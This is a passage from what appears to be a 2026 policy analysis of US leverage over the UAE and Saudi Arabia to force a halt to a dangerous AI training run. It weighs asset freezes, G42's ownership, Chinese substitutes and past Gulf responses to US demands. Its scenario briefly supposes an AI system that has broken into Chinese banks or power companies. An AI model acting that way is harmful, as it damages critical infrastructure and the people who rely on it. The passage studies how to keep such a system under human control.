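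The freeze on Russian assets did not cause foreign investors to abandon American debt. By the Congressional Research Service's count, foreign holdings rose from $7.7 trillion at the end of 2021 to $9.2 trillion four years later, although the foreign share fell from 34 to 31 per cent because total debt grew faster. China cut its holdings, but it had already been diversifying its reserves for years. The Gulf funds made their record investments in the United States three years after the freeze.

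Other governments could assume they were safe from a freeze as long as they didn't invade a neighbour. They would find it harder to dismiss a freeze on the UAE, a partner that had just bombed Iran alongside the United States, especially if the evidence about the AI system was secret. A freeze on G42 alone would alarm them less, but it would also hurt the Emirati state less. A freeze on the state itself would therefore be the most likely to force a quick decision, but it is also the one a host would least expect Washington to impose.

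### Making G42 American

If G42 were an American company, Washington might not need to threaten anyone's savings. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become one, majority-owned by American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times in July. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 has also held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company.

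The plan for G42 to become a US company is vague. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that export control experts did not know what would count as a US company under the July 2026 export rule. G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares or put its most sensitive operations under a separate American board. G42 said only that it already had substantial American ties and was keeping its options under review.

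A real transfer of control would give a halt order much more legal force. The parent company's directors would face American penalties for defying it, and they could tell engineers in Abu Dhabi to stop a run. The US government could go further and take a "golden share", a special stake with veto rights like the one it obtained in US Steel, and include the right to order a shutdown. The Emirati government would also lose less face if the company that had to halt were no longer its national champion.

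Registering a company in Delaware would do little to secure compliance if Sheikh Tahnoon still chose its managers. Even if Americans owned the whole company, its buildings, power supply and most of its staff would remain under Emirati law, and the UAE could still send police to keep the machines running.

In October 1973 American oil companies still owned 75 per cent of Aramco, which produced Saudi Arabia's oil. When King Faisal imposed an oil embargo on the United States, Aramco carried it out, even cutting off supplies to the US military. Its American owners had more to lose in Saudi Arabia than in Washington. An American-owned G42 could face the same choice between Washington and its host government if most of its computers were in Abu Dhabi.

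American ownership would also hurt G42's business. The company offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", meaning computing that stays under their own legal control. American investigators with a warrant can demand data that a US company holds anywhere in the world, so customers would have less reason to believe that promise. Abu Dhabi may therefore prefer a change that formally satisfies the Commerce Department without changing who has control.

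### Gulf money in American AI

MGX jointly led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February. It also joined the group that bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, in a $40 billion deal, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s money man pledges accelerated US investment*. The UAE and its partners have committed to build 5.7 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States, more than is planned for the entire Abu Dhabi campus. This is partly an obligation, since the UAE agreed to fund American data centres at least as large as those it builds at home, according to Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy*.

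A freeze on MGX would stop it from investing in AI developers' next funding rounds and could leave half-built American data centres looking for new backers, but it would not take back money the developers had already received. Developers that can sell shares to the public would cope better. No Gulf investor is close to controlling Anthropic. But some of the companies advising the White House on whether a system had to stop might be counting on Emirati money. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, which both own part of G42, would also lose from a cut-off, and both have influence in Washington.

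### World Liberty Financial

On January 16, 2025, four days before President Trump's second inauguration, an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Eric Trump signed the deal. The buyers paid $187 million up front to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities belonging to the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's envoy, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company* (Jaramillo, 2026). Two senior officers from Tahnoon's companies joined the board. Trump later disclosed that he had received $263 million from the sale.

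Critics charge that the UAE was buying influence over chip exports, which Tahnoon was seeking at the time. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told a House hearing in July that the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". A lawsuit filed in October alleges that the investment violated the constitutional ban on presidents accepting benefits from foreign states without Congress's consent, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

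The White House denies any conflict of interest and says Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children. It also says Witkoff has divested from the company and takes no part in official matters that could affect his finances. World Liberty says neither man was involved in the transaction and calls any link to chip policy "100% false". Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told the House hearing that he had not discussed Emirati chips with the Trump family or the company's executives.

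The sequence of events doesn't prove that the investment bought the chips, and the UAE's part in the Iran war could also explain the July rule. But the deal could weaken an American threat even if nobody did anything improper, because the decision rule depends on the host's beliefs. In that rule's first example, a host complied because it put the chance of punishment for refusing at 60 per cent. If Tahnoon thought his business with the president's family cut that chance to 25 per cent, the same host would refuse.

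The money already paid gives the Trump family little reason to protect Tahnoon, since a freeze wouldn't make them return it, but they could lose future business. A freeze on Tahnoon's investment vehicle would block its 49 per cent stake in World Liberty and bar Americans from dealing with the vehicle, although the stake is just too small for World Liberty itself to be blocked automatically. Trump could also punish a refusal harshly to show that nobody had bought him. The change of control in Congress makes an investigation of the deal more likely.

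Saudi Arabia has ties to the Trump family too. PIF put $2 billion into the investment firm of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, and the firm later joined PIF in buying Electronic Arts. Riyadh might take similar comfort from these ties, but Trump reportedly refused its earlier requests for help against the Houthis, which suggests that such ties don't guarantee his support when giving it has serious drawbacks.

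## What China could offer instead

A threat from Washington is weaker if the host state can get from Beijing what Washington would withhold. Both states could switch to Chinese AI models today. China probably could not supply large numbers of chips for at least two years, and there is no sign that it would defend either state.

### Chips

Huawei is the most likely Chinese supplier for a large foreign data centre. It aimed to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, fewer than its customers wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, citing Bloomberg, reported an earlier plan to make 600,000 of the older 910C chips.

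Each of these chips is much less powerful than one of Nvidia's. The table uses figures from the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Speeds are peak ratings in quadrillions of calculations per second, using FP8, a compressed number format.

| Chip | Release | Peak speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | 10 | 279 GB |
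| Nvidia R200 | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 288 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 144 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 288 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 384 GB |

The table probably overstates the performance of the B300, the processor in Nvidia's GB300 systems. Its listed speed appears to be based on a shortcut that doubles the figure by skipping some calculations. Without that shortcut, one B300 would equal about five Ascend 950DTs instead of ten.

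At five Huawei chips for each licensed chip, Huawei would need to supply 175,000 to match the 35,000 in Humain's licence. That is almost a quarter of its 2026 production target for the 950PR, which has the same rated speed as the 950DT. Matching the 350,000 chips that Stargate UAE might hold would take more than two years of production at the target rate.

Gulf buyers would also compete with Chinese buyers for Huawei's chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei recently raised that chip's price by 60 per cent, citing scarce components. Its rotating chairman Eric Xu said in September that the company could not meet demand in China and had no plans for a full international push, though it sells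 limited volumes to a few countries he didn't name. The Straits Times mentions Malaysia and Egypt as markets Huawei is exploring, but neither Gulf state.

The shortage could ease if Chinese companies can buy more American chips. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) relayed news of such approvals in November. Beijing could also decide to make Chinese companies wait for chips to gain a foothold in the Gulf. The Middle East Institute thinks that China may be able to support gigawatt-scale sites abroad within a few years, but that only the United States can do so now.

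Even with enough chips, moving a training run from Nvidia's hardware to Huawei's would be slow. The developer would have to:

1. save the model's current state, including the values that guide the next training steps;
2. rewrite the parts of its program that depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software, to work with Huawei's equivalent, CANN;
3. divide the model differently, because a 950DT has about half the memory of a B300;
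4. check that training behaves the same way on the new machines before continuing.

Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek before it launched its V4 model so that customers could run the model on Ascend chips. Training is harder, and leading Chinese developers still do most of theirs on Nvidia hardware. Xu expects many of them to start training on Huawei's 950DT next year, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* reports that Huawei counts only 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips. A Gulf company would therefore struggle to hire people who had trained models on them.

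A host that refused a halt order wouldn't need to move the run, since the Nvidia chips already on site would keep working. Chinese supply would matter in later years, when the host needed replacements. If a site of 35,000 chips lost 9 per cent of them in a year, replacing the lost computing power would take about 15,750 Ascends, roughly 2 per cent of Huawei's 2026 target. The Ascends could take over routine work and free the remaining Nvidia chips for training.

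The host would lose more if it fell behind over two to four years, and by then Huawei may have much more to sell. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, wants to increase its most advanced production fivefold over two years. But under Huawei's own plans, its 2029 chip will have less than half the rated speed of the chip Nvidia is releasing now.

Buying from Huawei could also make an American cut-off last longer. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach US export rules. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, promised American officials that his company would not buy Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). A Saudi government that hoped to repair relations within months would have good reason to hold Humain to that promise.

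### Models and cloud services

Software is much easier to replace. Several Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. DeepSeek released V4 in formats that work with Nvidia's software, so G42 or Humain could run it on chips they already have. Once they had a copy, neither Washington nor Beijing could withdraw it.

An Emirati ministry that kept a Chinese model as a backup could restore basic service within hours or days if an order like the one to Anthropic in June cut off its American model. Its technicians would need to reconnect the software that relied on the American model, and the answers might be worse.

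Humain has already released an Arabic-language model built on one from the Chinese company MiniMax. An order to halt a more capable successor would have to go to Humain itself.

Both governments also use Chinese cloud companies. TAMM, Abu Dhabi's platform for government services, relies on Tencent Cloud, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. Huawei Cloud has been helping the Saudi government build a data platform in Riyadh, and Huawei opened an AI data centre there in September 2023.

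Saudi Arabia added to these ties this autumn. At a technology conference in Riyadh, ByteDance's cloud business, BytePlus, announced its first physical cloud infrastructure in the Middle East, with the Saudi telecoms company Mobily. Tencent Cloud, which has invested $150 million in the kingdom, obtained a licence to serve government and financial customers, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Chang's *Saudi Arabia signs construction, smart-city deals with Chinese firms as cooperation grows* reports that a Saudi company also signed an agreement with ByteDance on AI planning.

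The Saudi government could therefore move some of its work to Chinese providers if American cloud companies left. But storing records and running ordinary applications needs far less specialised hardware than training a large model, so these providers would be more useful for keeping ministries operating than for helping Humain compete.

### Arms and protection

China has sold Saudi Arabia weapons that the United States would not sell it. Saudi Arabia's missile force has bought long-range Chinese ballistic missiles since the 1980s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The UAE has bought Chinese armed drones and training jets, and its air force has trained with China's. But China has no permanent military presence in the Gulf, and American suspicions about Chinese construction at Abu Dhabi's Khalifa port suggest that Washington would object to one.

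Neither these weapons nor the exercises would help much against an Iranian or Houthi missile. Ballistic missiles can deter an attack but can't intercept incoming missiles. China makes air-defence systems, but it can't supply interceptors for Patriot or THAAD batteries, and a Chinese system would need new crews, training and connections to the radars already in use. If American crews stopped defending Abu Dhabi, China could do almost nothing to replace them within a week.

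China also seems unwilling to protect the Gulf states. It condemned the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, then abstained in March when the UN Security Council voted 13–0 to condemn Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan, according to The National's *Iran war tests China's balancing act* (2026). Beijing denied giving Iran military support, but Semafor's *Gulf states push China to restrain Iran* cited reports that China was supplying satellite imagery and shoulder-launched missiles. If those reports are right, China, which some see as an alternative protector for the Gulf, was helping Iran while Iran fired at Riyadh and Abu Dhabi.

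China's most useful contribution would be diplomatic. It brokered the 2023 agreement that restored relations between Saudi Arabia and Iran, and it buys much of Iran's oil. According to The Straits Times' *Can China restrain Iran?* (2026), by late July Gulf governments were asking it to use its influence with Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. But the strait was still closed in December. The 2023 agreement had also failed to protect Saudi Arabia, whose foreign minister said in March that trust with Iran had been "completely shattered".

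In *China and the Gulf states beyond the Iran war*, Meiton and Jerdén (2026) call China's conduct "strikingly passive" and expect it to stay that way. China can arrange safe passage for its own ships and benefit from American protection of the sea lanes without paying for it. Riyadh also seems to expect little from China, since it made its new defence pact with Turkey and Pakistan rather than with China. China therefore does very little to reduce what a Gulf state would lose without American protection (L).

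### Oil and trade

China's strongest offer is as a customer. Before the war, the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), which include Saudi Arabia and the UAE, sold it almost four million barrels of crude a day, according to a Foreign Affairs analysis summarised in Digi24's *Strategia Chinei în Golf*. At $80 a barrel, those sales would be worth nearly $117 billion a year. China took roughly a quarter of Saudi Arabia's crude exports in 2024, and probably a similar share of the UAE's. The GCC's trade with China totalled almost $300 billion that year, more than its trade with the United States and the European Union combined.

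The UAE also earns a great deal from non-oil trade. *The UAE’s Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025) cites a UAE government figure of $82 billion for non-oil trade with China in 2023, up 34 per cent in two years. Much of this trade passes through Dubai, where Chinese companies have regional offices.

These sales would give a host some income if Washington froze its American assets. Chinese buyers could pay in yuan, which the host could spend on Chinese machinery, food and consumer goods. But yuan would be much less useful than dollars for defending a currency fixed to the dollar, and many banks and shipping companies would avoid a government under American sanctions. With Hormuz closed, neither state can export as much oil as usual, even to China.

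Beijing could also use trade as a threat, because Chinese refiners have other suppliers, including Iran, whose oil they buy at a discount. A Gulf ruler who replaced American investment with Chinese trade would still depend on a foreign government, and China would have no obligation to help him in a war.

### Keeping both relationships

Gulf governments hedge by keeping useful ties with China so that the United States cannot dictate terms. They rely on the United States for protection and advanced chips, while selling oil to China and buying cheaper technology from it. The Carnegie Endowment finds that economic ties with China make Gulf states less willing to follow Washington on matters outside core security.

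Saudi Arabia hedges between American and Chinese partners within a single industry. Most of Humain's partners are American, and *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening* (Dent, 2026) records that the company announced deals with AMD, Cisco, Microsoft and Amazon in the week of the Riyadh conference. Other Saudi companies signed with Chinese firms the same week. Dent, a former Pentagon official, concludes that Riyadh wants autonomy but clearly prefers American partners. Saudi Arabia gains nothing from choosing before it has to, so it can hold that preference for decades without giving up its Chinese contracts.

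A Gulf state that keeps a Chinese alternative open weakens American threats in two ways. It would lose less if Washington carried them out, and Washington is more reluctant to do so because the state might turn to China. The second effect can be larger, and it depends more on what American officials fear than on what Huawei can deliver.

In the earlier example of a believable threat, the host gains 20 by refusing. The pressure to comply is (q − a) × L.

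| What changes | L | q | a | Pressure to comply | Host's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50 | Complies |
| China could replace a fifth of the loss | 80 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40 | Complies |
| Washington also hesitates to punish | 80 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 24 | Complies |
| Chinese ties also make punishment likelier after compliance | 80 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 16 | Refuses |

The last row shows a drawback of hedging that also makes compliance less likely. American officials have repeatedly restricted chips because of Gulf states' ties with China, so a host with many such ties may expect to lose its supply even if it obeys a halt order.

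American officials would probably stop hesitating if Riyadh openly broke with the United States, because the fear of driving it towards Beijing restrains them only while it might still stay. A ruler who responded to the first threat by signing a large contract with Huawei would therefore lose most of this protection.

### Has the UAE already chosen?

Emirati officials say they have stopped hedging between the United States and China in AI, and the country's actions suggest that this is true. In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said "We cannot work with both sides," according to Tom's Hardware's *Company under CIA investigation for possibly allowing China access to U.S.-designed supercomputer*. G42 later removed Chinese equipment from its data centres and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. The UAE has since publicly committed to the United States as its main technology partner,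 invested in American AI developers and fought alongside American forces.

The evidence against a clean break with China mostly concerns money and contacts. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees, as Adamson recounts. In February 2025 a delegation of 140 senior Emirati officials visited China to discuss investment, including in new technologies. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation that NEWSru.co.il summarised in July 2026, American intelligence found information that contradicted G42's promises to distance itself from China, and G42 employees kept in touch with Chinese state companies.

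Much of this predates the war and the July export rule, and none of it proves that G42 passed American technology to China. Owning shares in Alibaba through Lunate is also not the same as having a Chinese chip supplier, and Lunate's investments could not replace failed Nvidia processors if Washington stopped deliveries.

The Emirati claim therefore looks mostly right about chips and exaggerated about everything else. Because G42 has given up Huawei's hardware, it would lose more from an American cut-off than it would have in 2022. But its remaining Chinese ties give Washington a separate reason to punish it, so an American promise to spare it if it complies is harder to believe.

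The April deadline for G42's licence-free status may be a better test than any of these statements. EnterpriseAM notes that if G42 became an American company, it would damage the idea that a Gulf company could be a major force in AI outside the two superpowers. If Abu Dhabi handed over real control of G42 anyway, it would be hard to argue that it was still hedging in AI.

Saudi Arabia has made a narrower choice: Humain has ruled out Huawei equipment, but Chinese companies are still expanding elsewhere in the Saudi technology sector. *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) reports that a senior Saudi official recently praised a "great wave" of Chinese innovation. After a dispute with Washington, Riyadh could build on these ties more easily than Abu Dhabi could, though it would still lack chips.

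### What Beijing would want in a crisis

China does not appear to have said publicly what it would do if the United States ordered a halt in the Gulf. The nearest thing to a clue comes from Huawei's Xu, who said in September that Chinese AI was not yet powerful enough for its developers to see the dangers that American companies report (Reuters, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, 2026). *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Chinese developers to build faster. Xu sells the chips those developers would use, and he doesn't speak for the government.

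China might welcome the order. If OpenAI had to stop a training run in Abu Dhabi, the delay would set back one of China's American competitors at no loss to China. Chinese officials could also tell other governments that Washington switches off data centres on its partners' territory, which would help Huawei sell to those governments.

China might demand a halt itself if the system had broken into Chinese banks or power companies, and its demand would make compliance much easier to secure. The host could no longer expect China to soften the loss from an American cut-off, and it might lose oil sales to China as well. It would also have better evidence of danger, because two rivals with little reason to help each other would be giving it the same warning. Halting would also look less like giving in to Washington.

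Beijing would have the most reason to help a host that refused to halt if Chinese leaders thought the emergency was an excuse to keep advanced AI in American hands. The quickest help it could offer might be engineers. Chinese developers train on Nvidia hardware, so China has many engineers who could keep a Gulf cluster running after American technicians left. In return, Beijing might ask for computing time or a copy of the model. American officials would fear China getting either one more than they would fear a few extra days of training, so even an unlikely Chinese offer could make them cautious about threatening the host.

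But China would be taking a serious risk for a government it has not been willing to defend. The system might really be dangerous, and Washington could cancel the chip sales it has just approved for Chinese companies. China has avoided a military role in the war even though the fighting has disrupted its oil supply. It would probably call for restraint and offer commercial deals after the emergency had passed, too late to influence a host deciding that night.

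The Chinese government would have to be involved if the dangerous model belonged to a Chinese company. ByteDance's subsidiary BytePlus will soon have its own cloud infrastructure in Riyadh, and if the model were running there, Washington would have no American developer or operator to instruct. The Saudi government could still cut the power, but only ByteDance, which answers to Beijing, could shut the model down remotely.

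## How the UAE and Saudi Arabia have answered past US demands

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have each refused important American requests while relying on American protection, and they have seldom suffered much for it. They have also complied several times, usually when they stood to gain something specific or had their own reasons for doing so.

The record can't show how often the UAE and Saudi Arabia comply with US demands, because American officials choose which demands to make and which to drop. In June 2026 Trump committed Gulf money to a $300 billion reconstruction fund for Iran. Al Lawati and Robertson (2026) found little evidence in *Trump’s Gulf allies fear his Iran agreement is a ‘disastrous turning point’* that Gulf governments had agreed, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he would not ask for the money on his tour of the region, so no government had to refuse. But individual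 cases can show what led each state to act, how long it took and what followed when it refused.

### Oil in 1973 and 2022

In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States. Abu Dhabi announced its embargo on October 18. Saudi Arabia followed two days later, after President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in emergency aid to Israel.

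Secretary of State Henry Kissinger flew to Riyadh in November and again in December to ask King Faisal to resume oil sales. Faisal wanted Israel to leave occupied Arab land first. Kissinger said publicly that the United States might have to consider countermeasures if the embargo continued. The Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, replied that the kingdom could cut its production by 80 per cent and would blow up oilfields if American forces tried to seize them.

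Saudi Arabia and most other Arab producers lifted the embargo on March 18, 1974, about five months after it began. By then Kissinger had brokered an Israeli pullback from the Suez Canal and was working on another in Syria, so Faisal had obtained part of what he wanted. Refusing had also been profitable, because the price of Gulf oil roughly quadrupled between October and January. In June Saudi Arabia and the United States signed an agreement on economic and military cooperation.

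Faisal had much less to lose than his successors do. The United States no longer ran an air base in the kingdom, and Riyadh was not under missile attack. The 1973 embargo shows that Saudi Arabia could defy Washington over oil and Israel, but it is weak evidence that a kingdom that needs American interceptors would do the same.

The oil dispute of October 2022 is a better test, since by then Saudi Arabia relied heavily on American air defences. OPEC+, the oil cartel and its allies, was about to cut its production quotas by 2 million barrels a day. According to the Saudi foreign ministry, American officials suggested postponing the decision by only a month, until after the midterm elections. Saudi Arabia refused, and the group approved the cut on October 5.

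President Biden said six days later that there would be "consequences", and some senators wanted to freeze arms sales. No serious penalty followed. In November his administration told an American court that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had immunity from a lawsuit over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and by 2024 it was negotiating a defence treaty with the kingdom.

The Saudi government earned about two-thirds of its revenue from oil in 2022. It exported roughly 7 million barrels of crude a day, so each extra dollar on the price was worth about $2.6 billion a year. The UAE, then an OPEC member, also voted for that year's cut in oil production, and its energy minister insisted that the decision was purely technical. In 1973 and 2022, both states put their oil policy ahead of an American request.

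### Chinese networks, a port and a company

The UAE's disputes with Washington over China had more varied results. On President Trump's last day in office in January 2021, the UAE signed an agreement to buy up to 50 F-35 fighters, part of a package worth about $23 billion. The Biden administration said it would go ahead with the sale but wanted the UAE to remove Huawei's equipment from its mobile networks, because it feared China could use the equipment to gather information about the aircraft. Bloomberg reported in June that American officials wanted the equipment removed within about four years, and that the Emiratis said they would need more time and an affordable alternative.

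In December 2021 the UAE suspended the F-35 talks. An Emirati official cited technical requirements, restrictions on how it could use the jets, and cost. Less than two weeks earlier the UAE had agreed to buy 80 Rafale fighters from France. It gave up the F-35s by refusing the US terms, but Biden still named it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024.

The United States was pressing the UAE over Khalifa port at the same time. In spring 2021 American intelligence agencies concluded that China was secretly building what looked like a military facility at the port, north of Abu Dhabi city, according to The Wall Street Journal. Biden raised the matter with Mohamed bin Zayed, then Abu Dhabi's crown prince, and US officials visited in September to show the Emiratis what they had found. The UAE stopped the work. Its diplomatic adviser, Anwar Gargash, confirmed this in December but said the facility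 had never been military.

The Washington Post reported in April 2023, citing leaked American intelligence documents, that construction had resumed by December 2022. If that is right, Washington obtained a pause of about a year from the UAE. The UAE seems to have faced no public penalty for resuming.

G42 went further, agreeing to break with China by the time Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in April 2024. In June 2023 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had raised the company's Chinese ties with Sheikh Tahnoon at the White House. The US began requiring licences for chip sales to the UAE that October, and in January 2024 a congressional committee chairman asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. The company has since reportedly sold its holdings in Chinese companies and removed up to $2 billion of Chinese hardware from its data centres,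 according to Adamson.

The process took about ten months, and G42 may not have given up everything, since its Chinese investments reportedly passed to Lunate, another of Tahnoon's companies. But Washington worried most about the hardware, and removing it was expensive and hard to fake.

The reward came slowly. In January 2025, nine months after the Microsoft deal, the Biden administration issued a rule that capped the number of advanced chips the UAE could import each year. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect, but G42 did not get its own chip licence until November 2025, nineteen months after the deal. Emirati officials could reasonably conclude that complying with one American demand doesn't protect them from the next restriction. In the decision rule, that would raise *a*, the chance of losing out despite compliance.

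### Ending trade with Iran

The UAE had strong reasons of its own to stop trading with Iran, although the decision looks like the clearest recent case of compliance. Direct cargo shipping between the two countries stopped in early March, soon after the war began, and resumed in late June, according to PortNews' *UAE halts Iran trade and financial transactions after two ballistic missiles detected*. On August 18 the Emirati foreign ministry announced that all trade and financial transactions with Iran had stopped until further notice.

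Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Plan to Squeeze Iran’s Economy Will Live or Die in Dubai*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes weeks of lobbying in which US officials told the Emiratis that cutting off money linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard could hurt Tehran more than the naval blockade. On August 7 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on several Dubai companies and threatened foreign banks that dealt with them, according to CBS News' *Why Dubai may be vital to the Trump administration's economic war*. Trump spoke to the UAE's president hours before the UAE announced its decision, but it was unclear whether Washington was involved in it, according to Ynet's *Siege widens as the UAE takes its revenge on Iran*.

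Iran also gave the UAE reasons to act. Emirati officials accused it of attacking seven of their ships that month. They also said it fired two ballistic missiles towards the country on the day of the announcement, but Tehran denied this. People familiar with the decision told the Journal that the UAE had planned the measures partly to deter further attacks on its ships.

Experts disagreed about how much American pressure influenced the UAE's decision to cut trade ties with Iran. In NDTV's *What's Behind The UAE's Decision To Cut Iran Trade Ties?*, Esfandyar Batmanghelidj of the Bourse & Bazaar Foundation said that the UAE was under American pressure and wanted to show publicly that the two governments agreed. Mohammed Baharoon, who heads a research centre in Dubai, said that the decision was not about joining the US sanctions effort, and that Iran could not expect trade while it attacked Emirati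 tankers.

Baharoon's explanation fits the timing better. The UAE restricted trade in March, when Iran was bombarding the country, relaxed the restrictions in June when tensions eased, and tightened them again after the attacks on its ships. American lobbying may well explain why the August measure covered finance as well as cargo, and why the UAE announced it so publicly.

Halting trade with Iran was a real but limited sacrifice for the UAE. That trade came to about $28 billion in 2024, roughly 3 per cent of the UAE's non-oil trade. The Business Times' *Iran risks losing key economic lifeline with UAE halting trade* reported that it was unclear how much of it had survived the war. Much of the money Washington most wanted to stop also moves through shell companies and exchange houses. The US Treasury linked $9 billion that passed through accounts at American banks in 2024 to hidden Iranian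 activity, and companies in the UAE received 62 per cent of it. Eric Alter, dean of Abu Dhabi's diplomatic academy, said the government could close official banking and major ports but could not police every trader and small boat across seven emirates.

Emirati officials described the halt as one step in a gradual escalation and wanted to keep some channels to Tehran open. A government can announce full compliance and then decide over the following weeks how much to enforce.

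### Bases and airspace in the 2026 war

Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, all the Arab Gulf governments had said that American forces could not use their territory for operations against Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Arab Gulf states consider Plan B*. Iran attacked the Gulf states anyway. The UAE then carried out its own strikes on Iran, and Saudi Arabia supported the United States militarily and diplomatically.

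The Emirati strikes don't seem to have been a response to a US demand. The Jerusalem Post's *US, Saudi Arabia clashed during Iran war over Operation Project Freedom* reports that Saudi officials complained to Washington about the strikes and wanted it to persuade the UAE to join diplomatic efforts instead. The UAE fought because Iran was attacking it, and the White House later rewarded it with easier access to chips.

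The best-documented refusal of the war came in May, during a ceasefire, when Saudi Arabia told the United States that it could not fly from Prince Sultan air base or cross Saudi airspace for Project Freedom. Trump had announced the operation, meant to protect commercial ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz, on May 3. The announcement surprised Gulf allies and angered the Saudi leadership, according to an NBC report carried by Dawn. The White House said it had notified its allies in advance.

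*Saudi Arabia Blocked Trump's Effort to Open the Strait of Hormuz* (Holliday, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Saudis refused to cooperate as more than 100 American aircraft were taking off. Trump called the crown prince on Monday and again over the next two days. He paused the operation on Tuesday, after about 36 hours. Only two ships passed through the strait on the operation's first day, according to New Lines Magazine.

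The White House then threatened to delay delivering the interceptors Saudi Arabia needed against Iranian missiles and drones. By Thursday Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had lifted their restrictions, as Güldoğan (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia, Kuwait lift restrictions on US military access to bases, airspace*.

Accounts conflict over who gave way. The US and Arab officials who spoke to the Journal said the threat worked. Ynet's *Saudi pressed Trump to halt naval Hormuz mission* (2026), summarising The New York Times, says that the crown prince refused to back down and that Washington shut the mission down. NBC's sources said that Trump paused the operation to regain access to the airspace, according to IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia denied US access to bases*.

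These accounts may describe different days. The crown prince could have held out until Trump paused the escorts, then restored access once the flights he objected to had ended. In that case, the threat may have added little to what Washington had already gained by pausing them. Riyadh also denied having conceded much. On Friday a Saudi source told the broadcaster Al Arabiya that the kingdom had not opened its airspace for offensive operations, according to Mediafax's *Arabia Saudită a refuzat să permită SUA utilizarea spațiului aerian*. Another source told AFP that the bases had stayed open throughout and that Riyadh had refused only the flights supporting this mission.

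The threat probably helped change the Saudi decision, since both Arab and American officials described it. It also shows that Washington was willing to threaten a partner's missile defences while Iran was still a danger to that partner. But even if the threat alone changed the decision, the change took about three days, and the operation had stopped by then.

Saudi Arabia faced consequences for the refusal even after it reversed course. Israel Hayom's *US weighs military pullback from Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that American officials were considering a smaller military presence in the kingdom. In June Rubio visited the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain but not Riyadh. Saudi officials took this as a snub, though the administration denied it was one. A ruler who expects lasting punishment for an initial refusal has less reason to reverse it the next day.

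The UAE does not appear among the states that closed their bases to the escort mission. Iran attacked it over the operation with 15 missiles and drones, its first such attack since the ceasefire, according to Fakti.bg's *Saudi Arabia and Kuwait reopen their bases and skies to US military*. But in mid-May the UAE and Saudi Arabia both refused to let American forces use their territory or airspace for new strikes on Iran, and Trump postponed an attack after Saudi, Emirati and Qatari leaders asked him to, according to IBTimes UK's *Major Setback for US*.

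### The cases side by side

| Case | What Washington wanted | Threat or offer | What the state did | Time | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil embargo, 1973–74 | Renewed oil sales | Hints of countermeasures; mediation with Israel | Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi held out until Israel began to pull back | 5 months | None lasting |
| Huawei and the F-35, 2021 | Huawei out of mobile networks | Up to 50 fighters | UAE suspended the talks | 11 months | The fighters |
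| Khalifa port, 2021 | An end to Chinese construction | Warnings about damage to relations | UAE stopped the work, then reportedly let it resume | Months to stop; resumed about a year later | None public |
| OPEC+ cut, 2022 | A one-month delay | "Consequences", promised afterwards | Saudi Arabia refused; UAE backed the cut | Days | None serious |
| G42, 2023–24 | A break with Chinese suppliers and holdings | Chip controls; Microsoft's investment | UAE complied on hardware, less clearly on holdings | 10 months | Did not refuse |
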